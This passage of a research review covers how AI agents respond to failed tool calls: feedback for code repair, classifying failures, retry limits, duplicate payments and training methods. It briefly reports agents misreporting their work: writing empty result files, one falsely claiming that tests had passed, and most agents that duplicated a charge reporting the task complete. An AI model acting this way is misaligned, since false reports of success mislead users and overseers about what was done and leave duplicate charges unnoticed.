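| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The test output gave no reliable advantage over the bare notice, and the two smaller models did worse with either than with no feedback. Verma attributes this to models' tendency to copy the failed program when they are shown it. Between 33% and 68% of retries with feedback were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of retries without feedback. The larger model copied about as much, but its first attempts were closer to correct, so copying them did less harm.

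In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) found some value in the facts themselves. The experiment used models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Showing the failed program with facts from its test run rescued 26 cases, compared with 11 for the program with generic advice in the same format and 8 for the program alone. But fresh attempts with no feedback also rescued 26, so the facts only offset the harm from seeing the failed program. In follow-ups, the strongest kinds of feedback did no better than messages with no content.

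These models are very small by current standards, and their results shouldn't be applied to frontier systems. But the results show why test feedback should be compared with fresh attempts made without it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher with test feedback than with no retry, but 6 points lower than when it retried without feedback.

Stronger models need less help with anything they can work out from the prompt. With a 32-billion-parameter version of the robot model, guided and unguided retries solved the same 52 of 55 failures on the stacking task, though there was little room for improvement. In Tomczak's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 92.9% of the queries when given the raw error and 94.9%, or two more queries, when given a category-specific prompt 17 times as long.

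Some raw messages are also clear enough to use without rewriting. *PROBE* (2026) notes that the compiler for the programming language Rust gives detailed, explicit error messages, which models can use effectively even when their first attempts are poor. Rewriting these messages is unlikely to add much. Runtime errors and mistakes in a program's logic are harder to correct, because the error text often doesn't identify the cause.

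When the cause of a failure is hard to find, a capable model can sometimes supply the diagnosis. *RefactorAssist* (2026) has one model explain why a reorganised program failed and another repair it. Repair rates were highest when the repairing model had the code changes, the error log and the explanation together, and they depended heavily on the quality of the explaining model. The best set-up, with GPT-4o as the explainer, repaired 38.0% of the remaining failures within two rounds.

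But a stronger model can't deduce facts that exist only in the environment. It may know Cypher perfectly but not how a company's database spells a customer's name, and it may not know which commands a particular game accepts. It might be better at finding these things out, for example by running a lookup before it tries again. Ray and Goyal tested only two fairly small models, so their 42-point gain may be far smaller with a current model, particularly if it can explore the game. A list of valid options from the tool would still save it the search.

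## Deciding whether to retry, change the call or stop

After a tool call fails, an agent can repeat the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends on the cause of the failure, which the error message may not show. Some models stop after a temporary error, while others keep calling a tool that will never work. A wrong choice can also do harm beyond failing the task. For example, repeating a payment may charge a customer twice.

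### Four kinds of failure

Woo and colleagues sort tool failures by the action each one requires:

| Kind | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A data service is briefly overloaded (HTTP 503) | Repeat the same call, if that is safe |
| Fixable | An edit fails because the text to replace is empty | Call again with the corrected value |
| Unrecoverable | A service refuses access without a token (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
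| Ambiguous | A file is missing | No single answer: try another path, run another command or report the problem |

The error text doesn't always show what kind of error occurred. A service that is "not available" may return in a second or never. A shell command that timed out may just be slow, in which case it will time out again if retried. Woo and colleagues treat both errors as ambiguous.

The right action also depends on the agent's other tools. If one product search is permanently down but another reaches the same data, the agent should switch to the second one instead of stopping. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds test episodes that require an agent to retry the original tool, switch to an equivalent one, or recognise that nothing will work. The benchmark fixes in advance which tools are blocked for the whole episode. With random failures, an agent that retries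 everything can look robust because the fault happened to clear.

### The same error, delivered in different ways

Woo and colleagues held the error text fixed and changed how the model received it. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared these forms:

| Form | Failed call and its result | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | One sentence at the end of the tool's result |
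| C2 | Removed | In a note, normally added to the user's original request |
| C3 | Kept | In the same note, in a new user turn after the failure |

The note restates the failed call, its arguments and the error. The guidance sentence depends on the kind of failure. For a transient failure, the guidance is that the same call should succeed on a retry. Because this sentence reveals the right action, the scores measure whether a model follows the guidance, not whether it could have diagnosed the failure alone.

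Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as looking up a flight or a parcel. These are the percentages of correct next actions with C0, C1 and C2:

| Model | Transient | Fixable | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 8 → 100 | 2 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 → 23 → 100 | 80 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 → 55 → 100 | 23 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
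| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 → 100 → 100 | 38 → 100 → 98 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 → 98 → 100 | 98 → 93 → 100 | 2 → 10 → 0 |

Without guidance, Qwen3-8B stopped after nearly every error, which explains both its perfect score on unrecoverable errors and its zero on transient ones. Llama-3.1-8B made another call whatever the error was.

Without a guidance sentence, the note lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping from 100% to 30% and Qwen3-8B's to 60%. Moving the error into the user's request apparently made both models more likely to call the tool again, whether or not another call made sense.

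C2 looks best in the table except in the Llama row, and the problem there isn't limited to small models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with C0, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3, so C2 broke a behaviour that had worked without any help. Stronger wording didn't fix the problem. Llama-3.1-8B ignored even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" in all 60 cases when the failed exchange was removed. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the exchange was kept and followed by a new user message. A new user message without the failed exchange didn't work, so both seem necessary.

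In a second study with new scenarios, C3 beat C2 by an average of 3.9 points for models of up to 35 billion parameters and 5.3 points for larger ones. But without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, C3 was 0.1 to 0.2 points worse than C2.

Woo and colleagues took 30 points from six sessions of a coding agent and inserted three kinds of error at each. With C3 guidance, one model acted correctly in 55.6% of cases and another in 57.8%, compared with 51.1% and 45.6% with C2. Only the second model's difference was statistically significant, and it shrank to 6.7 percentage points and lost significance when responses with additional calls no longer counted as correct. C3's advantage over no guidance was much larger, at 34.4 percentage points for both models.

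### What an exact diagnosis is worth

In those experiments, the program already had the kind of each failure. For a more realistic test, Woo and colleagues built C3 into the software that runs the model, where fixed rules classified each failure from its text. For example, the rules treat "permission denied" as unrecoverable and "rate limit" as transient. Failures that match no rule count as ambiguous and get no guidance.

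On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from transient faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On permanent faults it rose only from 48.3% to 51.0%. Models pass these cases by stopping, since this part of the benchmark offers no other tool for the step.

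On Loud/Quiet, the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. One better decision may not change the final state that the benchmark scores. The rules also didn't cover cases where a tool was missing.

The clearest benefit came in a small test with a coding agent. Each of six tasks required data from a service that refused access without a token. Without the added guidance, Qwen3-8B sent an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a result file in 33% of runs, although it had no data to put in it. Qwen3-32B sent an average of 3.8 requests and wrote a file in 50% of runs. One run ended with the agent claiming that the tests had passed. In all 12 runs with the guidance, the agent sent one request, reported the problem and wrote no file. When the service failed only briefly, the guidance raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate from 50% to 100% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 50% to 33%.

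The rules had plenty of room for improvement. Across ToolMaze's 1,176 explicit errors, they produced the correct guidance for 29.8%, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for 66.3%. Woo and colleagues also tested a client, meaning the program that calls the tools, that knew the exact fault in every run. It beat the rules by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones. Combined with the other published averages, that gives these pass rates on explicit errors:

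| Models | No guidance | Guidance from rules | Guidance from the exact fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | 25.5% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | 48.0% | 58.5% | 77.0% |

The last step doesn't isolate the value of a perfect diagnosis, because the two versions also delivered their guidance differently. The client added a sentence to the tool's result, as in C1, while the rules used C3. C1 was weaker for most models in the earlier studies, so an exact diagnosis delivered through C3 might do better. But Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested here, had done slightly better with C1 on transient and fixable errors. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of covering more errors from the benefit of avoiding wrong guidance. A fair test would use C3 for both versions and change only the diagnosis.

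Unlike a real client, this one also had information about whether a fault would clear, because the experimenters had inserted the fault. A client calling a real overloaded service has to estimate how long the overload will last.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Keeping a failed call in the context can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model chose among four candidate calls, one of which would fail. The average probability of choosing that call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the call and its error message were added to the context.

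To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. Most of the increase remained, and by this measure the text of the call accounted for 83% of it. Rewriting the error message, even to include a hint about the right argument, made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat slightly more likely.

Gumaan then let a model with half a billion parameters work through 24 office tasks, with different ways of handling failures:

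| Handling of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replace it with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Delete it and the error | 80% | 33% |
| Keep it but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

With so few tasks, the drops to 24% and 16% could be chance, but the rise to 80% and the fall to 8% are clear. Deletion did so badly because it restored the context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always writes its most likely output will then repeat the mistake. Adding some randomness to the output avoids this, which is probably why fresh attempts worked well in Verma's programming experiment.

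Blocking repeated calls kept the agent out of loops but did not help it find the right call. Blocking is also wrong after a transient error, when the agent should repeat the call. A program that breaks loops therefore needs to classify the failure at least roughly, or should allow a few repeats before blocking.

Larger models are less prone to this copying. When Woo and colleagues ran a similar measurement on their models, the record of a failed call made the models less likely to repeat it on average, but more likely to repeat it in about 12% of cases.

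Failed calls left in the context can still do some harm after the agent has moved on. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, paused Qwen3-8B partway through simulated household tasks and inserted failed calls that had changed nothing in the house. Three failed calls lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so about two thirds of the loss came from the longer context. Across all the comparisons, failed calls lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

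This is compatible with the case for C3, which concerns only the decision right after a failure. An agent could keep the latest failed exchange while it decides what to do and shorten it once a later call has worked, though none of these studies tested that combination.

### How many attempts to allow

An *attempt budget* limits how many corrections or model calls an agent may make. If attempts were independent, each would have the same chance of success. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) instead assumes that an attempt made with an earlier failure in the context has a different chance, normally a lower one. With p₀ for the first attempt and p₁ for each later one, the chance of success within K attempts is

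$$P_K = p_0 + (1 - p_0)\left[1 - (1 - p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

With a budget of 24 tool calls and eight calls per attempt, an agent can make three attempts (K = 3). If p₀ is 50% and p₁ is 30%, its chance of success is about 76%, compared with 88% if the attempts were independent. It would need five attempts to reach 88%. According to Gumaan, the model's fit to a well-known set of software tasks implies that assuming independence overstates the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

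The first few retries tend to give most of the benefit. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters made up to 50 attempts at short programming tasks. Four attempts gave 83% of the improvement from 50 and took 1.35 times as long to run as a single attempt. Eight attempts gave 93% and took 1.73 times as long as a single attempt. Such tasks suit retrying unusually well because a test can identify a working program and a failed attempt does no damage.

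Older results for agents show a similar flattening, though they count rounds within a run instead of complete attempts. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) tested agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 34 tasks. In one of the three agent systems, success rose quickly between rounds 3 and 10 and hardly at all afterwards. Current agents handle much longer tasks, so their success need not level off at round 10.

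The agents in *PAST-Bench* (2026) have limits of 30, 50 or 100 rounds, time limits of 5 to 20 minutes, or both. These limits keep a stuck agent from running up costs, but they apply whether or not the agent is making progress. Most of these agents also retry a failed request to the language model itself two or three times, usually waiting longer before each retry. This is fairly safe because asking a model for text changes nothing elsewhere.

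Lu and colleagues suggest stopping early when the same error keeps returning, much like CypherGuard's rule about repeated error codes. In one of their failed runs, an agent looked up a column whose name contained an extra space. It got an error, tried to fetch the whole row instead, got an empty result and kept failing until it ran out of rounds. Stopping early would have saved money, but the agent might have completed the task if it had been given a list of the actual column names.

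The four kinds of failure suggest separate limits on the number of attempts. An agent should retry a few times after a transient error, with growing delays, and not at all after an unrecoverable one. For a fixable error, a new error message is some sign of progress, so it makes sense to allow more attempts if the errors keep changing.

### When a retry repeats a payment

Retrying is riskier when a call changes something, because the agent may repeat the change, such as by booking a flight twice after a timeout. When a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, may have gone through or may still be processing, and the agent can't tell which from the timeout alone.

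Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle such cases, in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, social posts and similar work. A hidden record of every completed action showed whether the agent had done something twice. The six strongest models did so at these rates:

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
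| It succeeded 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models did well in the first case because they checked before retrying. In the second, a check made too early finds nothing, so the agent repeats the request and both go through. Duplicate delivery doesn't produce an error. The instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, two weaker models duplicated 51% of the actions that a check would have revealed, instead of 29%.

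Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests unless the delay has a known limit. If a request is lost, the agent must resend it to finish the task. A late request looks exactly the same to the agent as a lost one until it arrives, so the agent will resend it too.

Waiting helps when the delay is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking succeeded 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded only 84% of the time, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

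The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request per key and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li made keys available for every action that could cause a duplicate, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the late-request tests, retries with the original key never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

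Models can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The other two GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

Some well-meant safeguards made things worse in Li's tests:

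- Software that automatically retried failed requests cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%, because it had already repeated the action before the model learned of any problem.
- Agents duplicated more actions when they could check the result (28% to 31%) than when they couldn't (13%). Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator.
- A wrapper that promised to check before any retry made GPT-6 Sol ask the operator less often about late requests. Its duplicates in those cases rose from 50% to 71%.

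In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the user had little reason to look for a second charge.

These results limit when the guidance for transient errors applies. Woo and colleagues tested it mostly on tools that only read data, and they warn against encouraging a retry unless the call is harmless to repeat or protected by an idempotency key. Otherwise, the client has to find out what happened to the original request before retrying.

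### Training models to recover

Developers can also train a model to respond better to failures, for example by reinforcement learning. A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i gets reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts that earn an above-average reward (a positive advantage). If the reward depends only on the final outcome and every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Even when some attempts succeed, a final reward of zero doesn't identify the faulty step in a failed attempt or a way to correct it, as *ReGRPO* (2026) points out.

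Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn each failure into a new exercise:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each training example. A program scores the format, the choice of function, the arguments and the length, and applies an ordinary GRPO update.
2. The program selects the attempts with a broken format or an incorrect call and adds an error message to each. Format errors get a fixed message. For other errors, a second model compares the failed call with the correct one and writes a message like those from real tools.
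3. The model starts again from the original conversation, the failed call and the error message. It makes a new group of attempts, and training favours the ones that recover best. The newest failures come first, so that the exercises match the model's current mistakes.

The advantage in this last step is calculated by comparing different responses to the same failure. Ordinary GRPO only makes the failed call less likely, and gives the model no practice in responding to the failure.

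The table gives accuracy on BFCL, a benchmark of conversations that require several tool calls. The third row uses the same generic message for every failure:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 19.4% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Fission-GRPO, generic message | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
| Fission-GRPO, specific messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

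Practice at recovering from errors added about a point over GRPO, and specific error messages added another 2.6 to 3.6 points. For Qwen3-8B, the share of runs that succeeded after an error rose by 5.7 points, while the share that succeeded without any error rose by 1.75 points. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, since GRPO reached only 41.8% with the same 432 updates. But the best competing variant of GRPO scored 44.9%, so the lead over it is only about two points.

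Three features of the training limit what these numbers show. The GRPO baseline also scored individual calls, so the comparison isn't purely with outcome-only rewards. The model that writes the error messages sees the correct call and may reveal too much of it. Two people judged 96% of 100 sampled messages free of such leaks, but Zhang and colleagues' example of an acceptable message includes the value that the parameter needs. The exercises are built around a known correct call, so they mainly teach how to respond to fixable errors, not when to wait or give up.

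Bench2Robust covers more of the decision. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on episodes that required retrying, switching or stopping. They also tested a block of advice in the prompt, with alternative tools, rules for retrying and asking for help, and statistics on past recoveries. These are the results on new shopping tasks with frequent tool failures:

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
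|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Trained model | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The advice helped more than the training did. But the advice relied on statistics that were updated after each test episode using the benchmark's own assessment, which a deployed agent often wouldn't have. The training gave no reward for stopping correctly, because the benchmark can't count an impossible task as complete. Chen and colleagues also feared that such a reward would teach the model to give up too soon. However, they removed the whole reward from any run with four or more identical calls.

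The newest of these results, from November 2026, concerns avoiding failed calls in the first place. Wang and colleagues kept the reward for the final outcome and added a second signal, the share of a run's tool calls that executed without an error. They calculate an advantage for each signal and then combine the two:

$$A = (1 - \lambda)A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{valid calls}}$$

Here λ sets the weight of the second signal. If every attempt at a task fails, the model can still learn from the differences in how many calls worked. Task success for Qwen3-8B was:

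| Training | Maths with a code interpreter | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 31.4% |
| Final outcome only | 55.1% | 31.2% |
| Final outcome and valid calls | 58.4% | 41.2% |

On the household tasks, rewarding only the outcome didn't help, while the combined signal added 10 points. The combined signal also beat outcome-only training in the other four combinations of model and task. Among runs with at least one error, the success rate rose from 21.0% to 52.4% on the household tasks but fell from 19.4% to 10.7% in one of the image tests. The rise could reflect better recovery, or the remaining errors may have been easier to recover from.

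The second signal counts calls with silent errors as valid, so the model can learn to avoid these errors only from the final outcome.
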